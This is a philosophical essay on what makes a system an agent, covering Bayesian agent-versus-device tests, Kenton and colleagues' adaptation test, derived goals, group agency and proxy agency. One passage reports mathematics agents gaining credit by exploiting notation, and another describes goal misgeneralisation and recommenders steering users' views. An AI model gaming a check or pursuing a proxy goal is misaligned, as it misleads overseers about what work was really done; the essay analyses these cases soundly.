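Suppose a robot passes six junctions, turns left or right at each, and every time takes the turn that leads to the kitchen. The agent hypothesis is that it is heading for the kitchen but makes mistakes at some unknown rate, *ε*. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of six correct turns is the average of (1 − *ε*)<sup>6</sup>, which is 1/7. The device hypothesis is that the robot responds to the colour of a sign at each junction, with an unknown chance of turning left for each colour. If the six signs are all different colours, each turn has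 a probability of 1/2, and the whole route has a probability of 1/64. Then

P(agent | behaviour) = (1/7) / (1/7 + 1/64) = 64/71 ≈ 0.90

If all the signs are red and the kitchen is always to the left, the rule "turn left at red" also gives the route a probability of 1/7. The observer then has no reason to prefer either hypothesis and assigns each a probability of 0.5. Orseau and colleagues considered the thermostat a similar case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. By contrast, they thought it much easier to describe the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo as wanting to win than to list its many apparently arbitrary settings, even though the network only reacts to the position on the board.

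In their own experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. As an agent, it could have any of the balloons as its goal. As a device, it could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move. They scored each hypothesis by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the triangle's path, so a lower score means a better prediction:

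| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then another, if agents can switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents cannot switch goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |

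For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means that the triangle's behaviour was about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. The probability that the triangle was an agent was therefore about 0.999.

The random path was given a 0.92 probability of coming from a device, although neither hypothesis predicted it well. The calculation includes only these two hypotheses, so it divides all the probability between them.

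The last two rows of the table are more troubling. The triangle followed the same path in both, and changing only the observer's assumptions about agents reversed the verdict, which was overwhelming in each case. The robot's 0.90 also depends on the observer's assumptions, and would drop to between 0.7 and 0.8 if the observer had started with four equally likely destinations instead of one.

Orseau and colleagues intended the probability to be subjective, and said it takes the observer's background knowledge into account. They also considered counting any computer program as a device. Some programs work out how to reach a goal, so any agent could then be redescribed as a device, with a penalty that stayed the same however long anyone watched the agent.

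Interfering with a system is also more informative than watching it. If someone moved the kitchen, a robot that only turned left at red signs would carry on to the wrong room. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of change to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, claim that no such test can avoid relying on an observer's choices. They start from the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues applied to the bacterium, but split the condition about norms in two, which makes four. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that they call arbitrary:

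- *A boundary*. We can draw the line between an agent and its surroundings in many places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or not, depending on what the person is doing.
- *Being the source of its own action*. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But Kenton and colleagues, who work out such differences from a causal model, say that their results are relative to the variables in the model. Two reasonable sets of variables can disagree about whether it contains an agent.
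- *A goal*. We can say that even a broken thermostat which always sets the room to 20 °C has the goal of setting it to 20 °C. A reward function that gives every outcome zero also fits any behaviour at all, since every action is then equally good. We need some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
- *Adapting to what happens*. A rule that gives a different output for each input is adaptive if any change of output counts. If only a change in the rule itself counts, it is not.

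Together these choices make up a frame of reference, and Abel and colleagues conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame. They describe the argument as purely philosophical. They have not yet defined a frame mathematically or proved their conclusion formally, though they think the materials for both exist.

A defender of Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that Abel's group has left out the parts of the definition meant to avoid relying on an observer. In the original account, a bacterium's boundary and norm come from the bacterium itself, so nobody has to decide whether it would be useful to attribute a goal to it. This reply works better for bacteria than for people or machines, whose own norms are much harder to identify.

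Another difficulty is that a choice can affect an answer without being arbitrary. Whether a passenger is moving depends on whether we measure from the train or the platform, but once we have chosen, we can be wrong about her speed. Likewise, once we have said which changes count as adapting, it is a matter of fact whether a thermostat makes them. Some frames are also better than others. A frame in which Dennett's lectern has a goal gives us no new predictions. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that we might choose by predictive power. If so, their view is much closer to Dennett's than the word "arbitrary" implies.

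Whether a thermostat's target comes from inside or outside the system depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is only the box on the wall, whoever turned the dial set the target from outside. If it also includes the householder, the target comes from inside, but the system then contains a person who was already an agent.

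## Whether a maker's purpose can make its product an agent

A thermostat serves the purposes of both the householder who turns the dial and the engineers who chose its sensor, switch and wiring so that it would keep rooms warm. If the engineers' purpose is enough to make the thermostat an agent, it doesn't need to have anything like a desire. But people also make spoons for a purpose, and nobody thinks that a spoon acts.

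Kenton and colleagues offer a more careful way to take a system's makers into account. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit has a policy, and it would charge a different price if it learned that high prices had become more likely to drive customers away.

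Their contrasting case is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size and the water would have run past it. But someone who looked only at the result might think the rock was there to stop the water, since no other size would have done better. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticize the calculation by Orseau's group, which considers only what a system actually does and so may classify a lucky object as an agent. They add that the calculation shows little when a system makes a single choice between two actions, because "it went left" is already about as short as a description can be.

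### The mouse and the cheese

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square when the cheese is there, or slip to the left on one of the rare occasions when the cheese is on the left:

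P(cheese if it chooses right) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

P(cheese if it chooses left) = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

Going right is the better choice. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, with *q* = 0.1, the two probabilities swap. A real mouse that learns of the move will start to go left. A clockwork mouse that always goes right did as well as the real one before the move, but afterwards it gets the cheese only three times in ten.

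Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the advantage of going right, which is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). The sign of this product tells an informed mouse what to do:

| What changes | *p* | *q* | Cheese if right | Cheese if left | Informed mouse goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| The cheese is usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
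| The mouse usually slips | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both of these | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| The cheese is on the right less often | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

Experimenters could misjudge a mouse after either of the changes in the last two rows. If it keeps going right, it has not failed the test, because right is still the better choice.

Kenton and colleagues describe the situation with two layers of variables. The ordinary variables record which way the mouse chose on a single trial, where it ended up and whether it got the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which records how it comes about. The mechanism variable is *p* for the mouse's position, *q* for the cheese and the mouse's policy for the choice. If an experimenter pushes the mouse to the left once, its position changes but *p* does not. If she changes the ice for a hundred trials, she changes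 *p*, and the mouse has time to learn. A policy that responds to such lasting changes is the sign of an agent.

The same method can show what the agent wants. Suppose the experimenter starts handing out cheese on the toss of a coin, wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese will then stop adjusting to the ice. The experimenter should also check that the mouse adapts because of what its choice achieves. She can do this by moving it to a random square regardless of its choice. If it still turns left when the cheese moves left, it may just be pointing its nose at the smell.

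Kenton and colleagues prove that enough experiments of this kind will identify every decision and every goal correctly, under strong assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best policy once they learn of a change, which real mice don't always do. In a comment on their forum summary of the paper, Ryan Carey raised a more basic difficulty. The method starts from variables that somebody has already sorted into two layers, and nothing in a physical system determines what counts as a policy. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as one. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that repeating the same situation many times gives a natural way to sort the variables.

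### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns the heater on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the heater on. The woman with the electric heater would soon notice the problem, or we could tell her about it, and she would switch her heater off. The thermostat does not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent.

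However, if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. A *creation process* is the design, training or selection that gave a system its policy.

They reach the same verdict about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually changes its policy to earn more reward. Imagine that a robot learns to open a door by pulling the left-hand lever, and its developers then freeze its policy. If someone swaps the levers after that, the robot will keep pulling the left-hand one, which no longer opens the door. If someone had swapped them before training, the robot would have learned to pull the right-hand one. Only the training process is an agent, because it adapts to the change and the frozen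 policy does not.

This verdict does not apply to everything that has a history. A rougher sea would have given a pebble a different shape, but the sea did not shape it because of what a pebble of that shape would do. The thermostat's wiring does depend on its effects. If the designers had known that nobody would ever connect it to a heater, they would have had no reason to wire it one way rather than the other.

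The verdict still applies to many things. Suppose a plumber blocks a pipe with a rock she chose because it fits. If the pipe had been wider, she would have chosen a bigger rock. The rock together with her choice adapts in the same way as the thermostat together with its design, and so does a spoon together with its maker's work. Kenton and colleagues can accept this because they are describing the larger system, and the plumber was already an agent. But it doesn't show that a maker's purpose makes the product itself an agent. A letter does not become an agent just because its writer would have worded it differently for another reader.

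The larger system may also have stopped adapting. A thermostat can outlive its designers. If someone rewires its heater after that, nobody will redesign the thermostat, and saying that its creation process adapts only describes what the designers would have done decades ago. By contrast, the creation process is still running at an AI company that retrains its model every few months.

Everitt told Carey that a thermostat "inherits its agency" from its designers, and that a reflex reflects a decision by evolution, since it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. The word "inherits" is misleading, because the thermostat gets one result of its designers' ability to adapt, not the ability itself. Everitt seems to have noticed this problem, because he went on to suggest a separate category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. He included humans because we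 can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

A technical point in the paper may explain why thermostats can look more like agents than they are. If we leave a decision out of a model, the method will label that decision's effects as decisions. Suppose we model only the thermostat, the heater and the room, and compare heaters that warm with heaters that cool, giving the designers time to respond to each. The thermostat's switching will appear to adapt because the model omits the designers who changed it.

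Another problem with the method is that when a person and a robot have the same goal, it assigns all of their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it. We therefore can't use the method to determine whether a designer and a product that pursue the same goal are one agent or two.

A more elaborate thermostat could pass the rewiring test by itself if it reversed its own switch whenever the room's temperature had been moving away from the set point for ten minutes. It still could do nothing about a loose wire. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, treat adaptation as a matter of degree for this sort of reason. They propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change. On their view, a human is more of an agent than a fish, and a fish is more of one than a thermostat.

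### Systems that adapt to what they are told

The verdict on frozen policies needs care with large language models. Developers usually fix a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before anyone uses it, but the model can still change what it does. If a language model operates the heater and someone types that the "on" command now cools the room, the model can start sending the opposite command without retraining.

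Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turn Kenton's definition into a graded one. A system has what they call functional agency if it does three things:

- It chooses actions that serve some objective, using information from its environment.
- It represents how its actions lead to outcomes.
- It adapts when that relationship changes, so that it goes on serving the objective.

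Miehling and colleagues' thermostat meets only the first condition. They say a language model adapts to its context while its weights stay the same, and a robotic gripper updates its policy after failed grasps. Humans can also change the way they learn. Miehling and colleagues rate language models lower on the second condition because, in their view, a model by itself has only correlations between prompts and responses.

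A model with fixed weights does have a fixed policy, a single rule that determines what it writes from everything it reads, including the message about the heater. But much the same is true of the woman at the moment when we tell her about the rewiring, because her brain is already such that the news will lead her to turn the switch off. If a fixed way of responding to news ruled out agency, she would not be an agent either, at least for those few seconds. A clearer difference is how long the change lasts. She will still remember the news next week, while the model will go back to its old commands in the next conversation unless other software has kept a note.

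MacDermott and colleagues borrow a scale from Dennett, who distinguished creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. For example, a species adapts to cold by growing thicker fur over thousands of years, while a person puts on a coat. MacDermott and colleagues place language models at the top of this scale, with the systems that learn from others, because people can teach the models things in a prompt.

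But a system might be easy to teach and still make little effort to achieve what someone asks of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this effort separately from ability:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If the model would reach 17 centimetres by making full use of its ability to measure blocks, but actually reaches 16.5, its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring could still score 1 if it did as well as its poor measurements allowed.

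Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of a task separately to find out what each model could do. In one test, the model only had to estimate the height of a block, and it could take any number of measurements, each with random error. The researchers then gave it the same job as the first step in building a tower. All the models took fewer measurements per block in the larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure each one several times, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

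They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

These results are only indirect evidence about agency in Kenton's sense. In some tasks, the researchers replaced one action in five with a random one, but they never made a lasting change to what an action did, such as reversing two commands, to see whether the model would adapt. They measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt, not towards any goal training might have given the model. Newer models have also replaced all those they tested, and might score quite differently.

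Still, the experiment separates a goal's source from its influence, which are easy to confuse. A researcher had typed in the goal of building a tall tower a moment earlier, but how hard the model worked at it was a fairly stable feature of the model. A goal can therefore come entirely from somebody else and still have more or less influence on what a system does.

### Derived goals

A *derived goal* is a goal that a thing has only because its maker or user has it. A bread knife is for cutting bread because people made it and use it for that. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, calls this extrinsic purpose and contrasts it with the intrinsic purpose of living things, whose own activity directs them towards growth, survival and reproduction.

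The contrast goes back to Aristotle and Kant. In 1790 Kant observed that organisms and artefacts both have an intricate order that we would not expect to arise by chance. But a watch does not grow, repair itself or produce other watches. Kant thought that in an organism each part exists both by means of the others and for their sake. A tree's roots and leaves, for example, feed each other.

Rosenblueth and colleagues called a homing torpedo intrinsically purposeful because of how it works, whereas Nahas uses "intrinsic" to describe where a purpose comes from. A torpedo can therefore be intrinsically purposeful in their sense even though its purpose is entirely extrinsic in Nahas's sense.

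Nahas argues that twentieth-century attempts to understand organisms by comparing them with machines got the explanation backwards. We can explain what a knife is for only by mentioning someone who wants to cut something, so the purposes of artefacts presuppose agents and cannot explain what an agent is. This seems right as far as it goes. If every agent got its agency from a maker's purpose, each maker would need a maker too, and the explanation would never end.

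Searle made a similar distinction about meaning. Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean the way a thought or sentence is about something. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because English speakers use it that way, whereas a person's desire for milk is about milk whether or not anybody interprets it. Searle called the first kind derived intentionality, and thought computers and thermostats have only that kind.

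Dennett did not accept that people are special in this respect. In a 1987 essay he considered a drinks machine made to accept American quarters and then shipped to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so whether it is making a mistake depends on what people there are using it for, and Searle could agree with Dennett up to this point.

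Dennett then imagined somebody who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has himself frozen inside a large robot. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for centuries without instructions. It will need goals that its maker never thought of, and it might even put his capsule at risk by making bargains with other robots. According to Searle's distinction, all its goals derive from the man's wish to survive. Dennett pointed out that we are in a similar position, because natural selection built our bodies and brains to preserve genes, so if a derived goal is not a real goal, we have no real goals either.

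A defender of Searle could answer that natural selection does not want anything, so there is no goal for us to have derived ours from. That is a fair point about the word "derived". But the view that a goal is unreal whenever something outside the creature explains it still fails, because something outside us explains why we want food. Dennett's argument therefore removes one reason for denying that artefacts have goals. It does not show that the thermostat has any, since having a maker does not guarantee having a goal.

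The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that an internal state explains behaviour as a belief does only if the system's own learning gave the state its role in controlling that behaviour. The metal strip in a thermostat controls the furnace because it bends with the temperature, but this is the reason only because a designer knew about the bending and connected the strip to the furnace. When a rat learns that a tone comes before a shock, by contrast, the rat's own experience connects hearing the tone to running away.

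Dretske's view suggests a different verdict on the trained robot from the one Kenton and colleagues give. The robot pulls the left-hand lever because pulling it worked during training, much as the rat runs because of its past shocks. Nobody wired the robot to do this. Dretske considered how a system came to have its policy, whereas Kenton and colleagues test whether the policy could still change. A rat that could no longer learn would presumably still run away because it expected a shock. This is some reason to think that Kenton and colleagues' test is too strict for a system that has already learned.

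### Popa on human goals

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), Popa accepts that some AI systems have minimal agency, as Barandiaran's group defined it. But Popa argues that the goal these systems act on belongs to the people who research, design and approve them, not to the systems themselves.

Popa's example is a program that monitors people's mental health. When it cannot clearly interpret what a user has typed, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and suggests a helpline. This is the sensible way to err because the designers wanted people to seek help, not because of anything in how the software works. The program may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it, and may even set itself new goals, but Popa regards any such goals as sub-goals that serve the one its designers chose. Miehling and colleagues similarly say that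 functional agency is autonomy about means, not ends.

Popa contrasts AI systems with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction don't come from anyone's plans. Artificial organisms would belong with the AI systems, even if they could reproduce. Scientists might let them reproduce only because it was cheaper than building each generation, and the offspring would then exist to serve the research project. Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, also ties the purposes of AI to people and describes AI as an extension of human agency.

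Much of Popa's case is about responsibility. Suppose a robot toy learns to run around a flat and injures a child. If we describe only what the robot learned, it can seem that nobody is responsible. Popa thinks we avoid this by also considering what the designers wanted the toy to do and which other values, such as safety, it should have respected. This is a good reason to mention the designers when we ask who is responsible for the injury, but a weaker reason to deny that the toy has goals of its own. An employer may be responsible for what an employee does, even though the employee has goals.

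Sheepdogs are a harder case for Popa. People bred them over many generations to herd sheep, so a young dog's urge to run round the flock comes from a human plan, just as the behaviour of an artificial organism would. But it would be strange to say that the wish to round up the sheep belongs to the farmer rather than the dog, since the dog wants to do it even when the farmer would like it to stop.

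The dog also has biological goals that nobody gave it, as Popa could point out, but they don't affect whose goal the herding is. Where a goal came from and who has it now are separate questions. To answer the second, we have to look at the dog and ask whether something in it represents the gathered flock and moves the dog to bring that about, or whether the dog would change its route if the sheep or the gates were different. The same tests apply to machines. A bread knife would fail both, and a mental-health program might pass the second for some changes and fail it for others.

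### Judging a system by what it does

If the makers' wishes do not settle what a product is pursuing, we might ignore them altogether. The British management consultant Stafford Beer recommended this with the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does". He thought there was no point in claiming that a system exists to do something it constantly fails to do.

Beer applied the maxim, not very seriously, to his own journeys. He lived in west Wales, forty miles from a main-line station, and the diesel train that took him there was full of noisy tourists and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail. He granted that such examples might be absurd, but thought they supported the idea that an observer imputes a purpose to a system.

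The maxim is useful against organisations that describe themselves by their good intentions. If a factory claims to put safety first and its workers keep getting hurt, we should judge it by its accident record. Taken literally, though, the maxim implies that no system can fail at its purpose. A thermostat that breaks and lets the pipes freeze would have the purpose of freezing the pipes. The maxim also doesn't specify which of a system's many effects count as its purpose. A working thermostat warms the room, but it also clicks and raises the gas bill.

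The adaptation test helps to choose between these effects. We can ask which of them the system, or the people running it, would change their behaviour to keep. If Beer had bought a car and started to enjoy his journeys, the railway would not have altered its timetable to annoy him in some other way, but if the tourists had stopped coming, it might well have run fewer trains. This suggests that the people who ran the railway cared about carrying passengers and not about annoying Beer. The test keeps the sensible part of Beer's maxim, which is to rely on behaviour rather than official statements, but it also considers what would happen in other circumstances.

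### Products that depart from their makers' aims

A product can fail to do what its makers wanted because it breaks, or because it works well but pursues something else. AI researchers usually call the second case misalignment. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) claims that misalignment is the ordinary result of creating AI systems by machine learning and does not require any fault in the training.

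Suppose developers train a robot to leave buildings, and the exit in every training building is a red door. A robot that heads for exits and one that heads for red doors will earn the same reward, so training cannot favour the one the developers want. They will find out which they have only when the robot reaches a building with a green exit and a red broom cupboard. Although they made the robot, the developers face the same problem as an observer of Scheffler's cat, which sat in front of a refrigerator containing both milk and liver.

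Kenton and colleagues give the example of a content recommendation system, which may learn to nudge people towards extreme views because extremists' clicks are easier to predict. An earlier paper proposed to remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the user's real clicks. But developers commonly build the model from records of past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations changed people's minds. If people had reacted differently to those recommendations, the model would predict different clicks and the system would learn a different policy. By the adaptation test, the system together with its training therefore influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its designers chose the arrangement to avoid this.

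Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that some of Google DeepMind's mathematics agents got credit for solving problems by exploiting the notation, while others protested.

The organisers presumably wanted real proofs from all the agents, so this purpose cannot explain why some of them cheated and others complained. We also can't tell from the cheating alone what the cheats were pursuing. They may have been after the credit, or they may have followed a habit from training that happened to earn it. If the organisers closed the loophole and left the problems unchanged, an agent that was after credit should look for another loophole or start writing proofs, whichever was easier. An agent with only the habit would probably keep submitting the same trick after it stopped working.

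## Whether building an AI system makes its builder an agent

A maker's purpose does not make a product an agent, but perhaps having the purpose makes the maker one. The commenter on Steiner's post thought so. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. You are building an AI system.
2. Whoever builds an AI system wants something from it.
3. Whoever wants something is an agent with respect to it.
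4. Therefore you are an agent with respect to what you want from the AI system.

The conclusion that the builder is an agent follows from the premises, but building matters only as evidence that the builder wants something. Any other evidence of wanting would work as well. Someone who boils an egg presumably wants an egg, so by the same reasoning she is an agent with respect to the egg. Deciding not to build an AI would also be evidence of wanting something.

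By the third premise, someone can be an agent without doing anything. Suppose two sisters both want a program that will sort the family photographs. One spends a month writing it, and the other waits, hoping that somebody will write it. Under this premise, both are agents with respect to the photographs.

A more direct argument would start from the month of work. On the standard conception of action, a person who intentionally writes a program is an agent because writing it is an action, so the argument needs no separate premise about wanting. But it shows only that she is an agent in writing the program, while the commenter's conclusion is about what she wants from the program once it exists.

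### What "with respect to" can mean

If being an agent with respect to the photographs just means having a want that concerns them, the third premise is true by definition and tells us nothing new about the sisters. The premise is more informative if the phrase means acting in order to get the photographs sorted, or having some control over whether they get sorted. These three readings give different results:

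| Person | Wants them sorted | Acts to get them sorted | Has control over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister who waits | Yes | No | No |
| Sister who writes a program that fails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sister who writes a program that works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brother who could easily do it by hand but doesn't care | No | No | Yes |

Chai and Railton use "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. In their terms, the sister who waits is an agent even while she does nothing about the photographs. A defender of the third premise could therefore say that wanting something shows a capacity to act, whether or not the person uses it. But a person with a general capacity to act can still want things they can't bring about, such as better weather at last year's wedding.

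People also describe agency as relative to an observer. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker appeals to theorems by which a system is acting like an agent if you can't pump resources out of it. For example, you could pump money out of a man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. He will pay a penny for each swap, so after three swaps he has his original drink and three pennies fewer. The other speaker would rather say that a system which resists this is agent-like "with respect to you". This qualification seems sensible, since you might fail to exploit the man only because you have no cocoa to offer him.

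The commenter's phrase instead makes agency relative to a subject matter, so a programmer's confused preferences about hot drinks would not count against her agency with respect to her program.

### Whether every builder wants something

Writers on AI often take for granted the second premise, that builders and operators want something. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, opens by supposing that the reader wants to design an AI system to achieve some real-world goal. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues ask how to keep the behaviour of learning systems aligned with their operators' interests. The premise needs no defence in either paper because it is true of most likely readers.

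It fits a curious hobbyist less well. She builds a small language model to see whether she can, watches it produce a paragraph, and never runs it again. She wanted to build it but wanted hardly anything from it. Someone else might want to create an AI much as other people want a child, with no use for it in mind. The commenter supports the second premise by saying that people without wants have no reason to build. This shows that a builder wants something, but not that she wants something the AI will provide.

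Someone who builds a system under orders may not care whether it achieves its purpose. Anscombe described a man who pumps poisoned water into the supply of a house. He knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and only wanted his pay. She concluded that he pumps intentionally but does not intentionally supply the house with poison. An engineer who improves a shoe retailer's recommendation system for her salary may be in a similar position. She is an agent with respect to her code and her salary, but she may not care whether anyone buys more shoes. If her bonus depends on sales, she does want people to buy shoes, but only as a means to the bonus. The second premise is then true of her, though she still doesn't want quite the same thing from the system as her employer does.

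Most large AI systems have many builders, so it matters whom "you" refers to in the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes shared agency, in which people do something together, such as carrying a sofa, from collective agency, in which they act as a group organised by procedures. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a suitably organised group can be an agent with attitudes that most of its members do not share.

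Their argument uses a problem about voting. Suppose that three directors of a laboratory agree that they should build a system if and only if it would be useful and they can make it safe:

| | Would it be useful? | Can we make it safe? | Should we build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

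The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions of this kind, whatever the members think. The laboratory can avoid the inconsistency by voting on the first two questions and deducing the answer to the third, but it will then build the system even though two of its three directors think it should not.

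If the laboratory acts consistently on its procedure, we can reasonably say that it wants to build the system. Without such a procedure, it may have no settled want at all. Suppose it contains three equal factions:

- The first prefers a tutor to a translator, and a translator to a weather forecaster.
- The second prefers a translator to a forecaster, and a forecaster to a tutor.
- The third prefers a forecaster to a tutor, and a tutor to a translator.

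Two of the laboratory's three factions prefer a tutor to a translator, two prefer a translator to a forecaster, and two prefer a forecaster to a tutor. If the laboratory votes on each proposed change, it will pay for one redesign after another and keep returning to designs it has already abandoned. Everyone who works there wants something from the system, but the laboratory itself has no consistent preferences relative to which it could be an agent.

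Evolution seems to build things without wanting anything. *Practically-A-Book Review* compares it to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a chess program by increasing a number whenever it wins, and says that to a first approximation evolution "programmed" us in a similar way. If that counts as building, the second premise is false of builders in general. The commenter plainly meant only those who build for a reason, and could restrict the premise to them. But anyone who builds for a reason already acts on something like a desire, so we would have to know that a builder was an agent of this kind before we could apply the premise to her.

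### When AI systems do some of the building

This restriction matters when AI systems help build AI. Suppose a laboratory asks an AI system to design and run an experiment to improve the system's successor. If the system is a builder in the commenter's sense, it wants something from the successor. But we could equally say that it wants nothing and is therefore a tool people build with. The second premise gives us no way to decide between these descriptions. We would learn more by telling the system that its experiment won't improve the successor and seeing whether it changes the experiment.

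*Free agents* offers a reason to credit people for what such systems do. Even if a system perfectly follows a designer's rule, such as not harming any human, its behaviour still rests on the designer's understanding of good and bad. That may be right about moral understanding, but it doesn't settle whether the system wants to follow the rule. A new nurse may follow a hospital's safety rules without understanding the reasons for them and still badly want to follow them correctly.

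The people in such a laboratory could keep all their wants while doing less and less of the building. Someone who asks for a model that is better at chemistry and leaves the rest to other systems resembles the sister who waited, except that this person has made a request. Whether asking is enough for agency depends on how far a person's agency extends to the actions of others.

### Acting through somebody else

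In 1965 the philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out that we can describe an action as narrowly or as broadly as we like. If a man turns a key, opens a door and startles someone inside, we can say only that he turned the key, or we can include the results and say that he startled someone. Feinberg called this the *accordion effect*, because the description stretches and contracts while the man's hand movement stays the same.

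In the same way, a builder's action can include what her product does when the product is a simple tool. If she writes a program that deletes duplicate photographs, we can say that she deleted them. We usually stop extending an action this way when the next step is another person's choice. If a mother asks her son to open the window and he does, she got the window opened, but he opened it. So the less an AI system is an agent, the more naturally we can describe what it does as something its builder did.

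People can control a result through other agents. A restaurant owner who tastes the soup every evening and tells the chef to use more or less salt has control over how salty the soup is, although she never cooks. On the control reading, she is an agent with respect to the saltiness. The chef is one too, so two people can be agents with respect to the same thing.

Kirk Ludwig's *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014) examines how one person's action can count as somebody else's, as when a spokesperson makes an announcement on behalf of a group. When she announces that a company will close a factory, the company has announced it. Her words count as the company's only because other people recognise her role, so a passer-by who shouted the same words would not be making the company's announcement. Similarly, you can sell a house through a lawyer but can't go for a swim through one, because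 no accepted rule makes the lawyer's swimming count as yours.

Ludwig's account fits AI systems that buy tickets or sign forms in a user's name. If the airline's terms treat the booking as the user's, she has bought the ticket even if she never looked at it. This kind of agency comes from the rules, so she may still be the buyer if the system misunderstands her and books a flight to the wrong city. Proxy agency does not generally support inferring agency from wanting, since what a person authorised can differ from what she wanted.

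Other philosophers have asked whether a person acts intentionally when another agent produces the movement she intended. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads from a patient's brain how she intends to move, then deliberately stimulates the nerves that produce that movement. The patient moves exactly as she intended, and a different intention would have produced a different movement. Peacocke still thought that she had not moved intentionally, because an agent must originate her own actions. He proposed that, for a movement to be intentional, the causal chain from the person's intention to the movement must not pass through anybody else's intentions.

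John Bishop replied with a similar case in which the patient still seems to act. An assistant holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. She could not move without his intentional help, but when she raises her arm with it, she surely raises it herself. Bishop suggested that the difference lies in feedback. People normally use information about where their limbs are to adjust a movement as they make it. In the assistant's case this information returns to the patient's brain, whereas in Peacocke's case it goes to the neurophysiologist, if it goes to anybody. Bishop therefore required that feedback go to the agent's own mental processes if it goes to anyone's.

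*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* argues that this repair fails. If the neurophysiologist can carry the patient's intention to her muscles, he can also carry information from her muscles back to her brain. Both then receive the feedback, and we can regard them as parts of one larger system, so the feedback no longer distinguishes this case from the assistant's. The paper also describes a hypothetical patient who watches false images of her body in mirrors. If she happens to move as she intends, she succeeds by accident, because the information that reaches her brain does not come from her movement.

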